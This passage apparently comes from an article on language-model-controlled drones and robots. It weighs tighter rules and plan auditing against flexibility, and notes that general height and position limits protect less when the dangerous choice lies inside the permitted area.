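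Tighter rules also remove some of the benefit of using a language model. Schuck and colleagues acknowledge that their ready-made movements limit flexibility, although the same movements made large displays possible. The Bern system is easy to audit because the model writes its plan only once, but if the object it is looking for moves after that, the software reacts only when an action fails. Letting the model replan more often would help, but someone would have to check and approve more plans.

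The farmer could save one field, height and flight pattern under a button marked "survey north field", and he would then not need a language model. The model is useful for requests that have no button, but nobody will have written specific rules for those requests either. General limits on height and position still apply, so the worst result on this farm is probably a wasted battery. The same limits would give much less protection in a job where the dangerous choice lies inside the permitted area.
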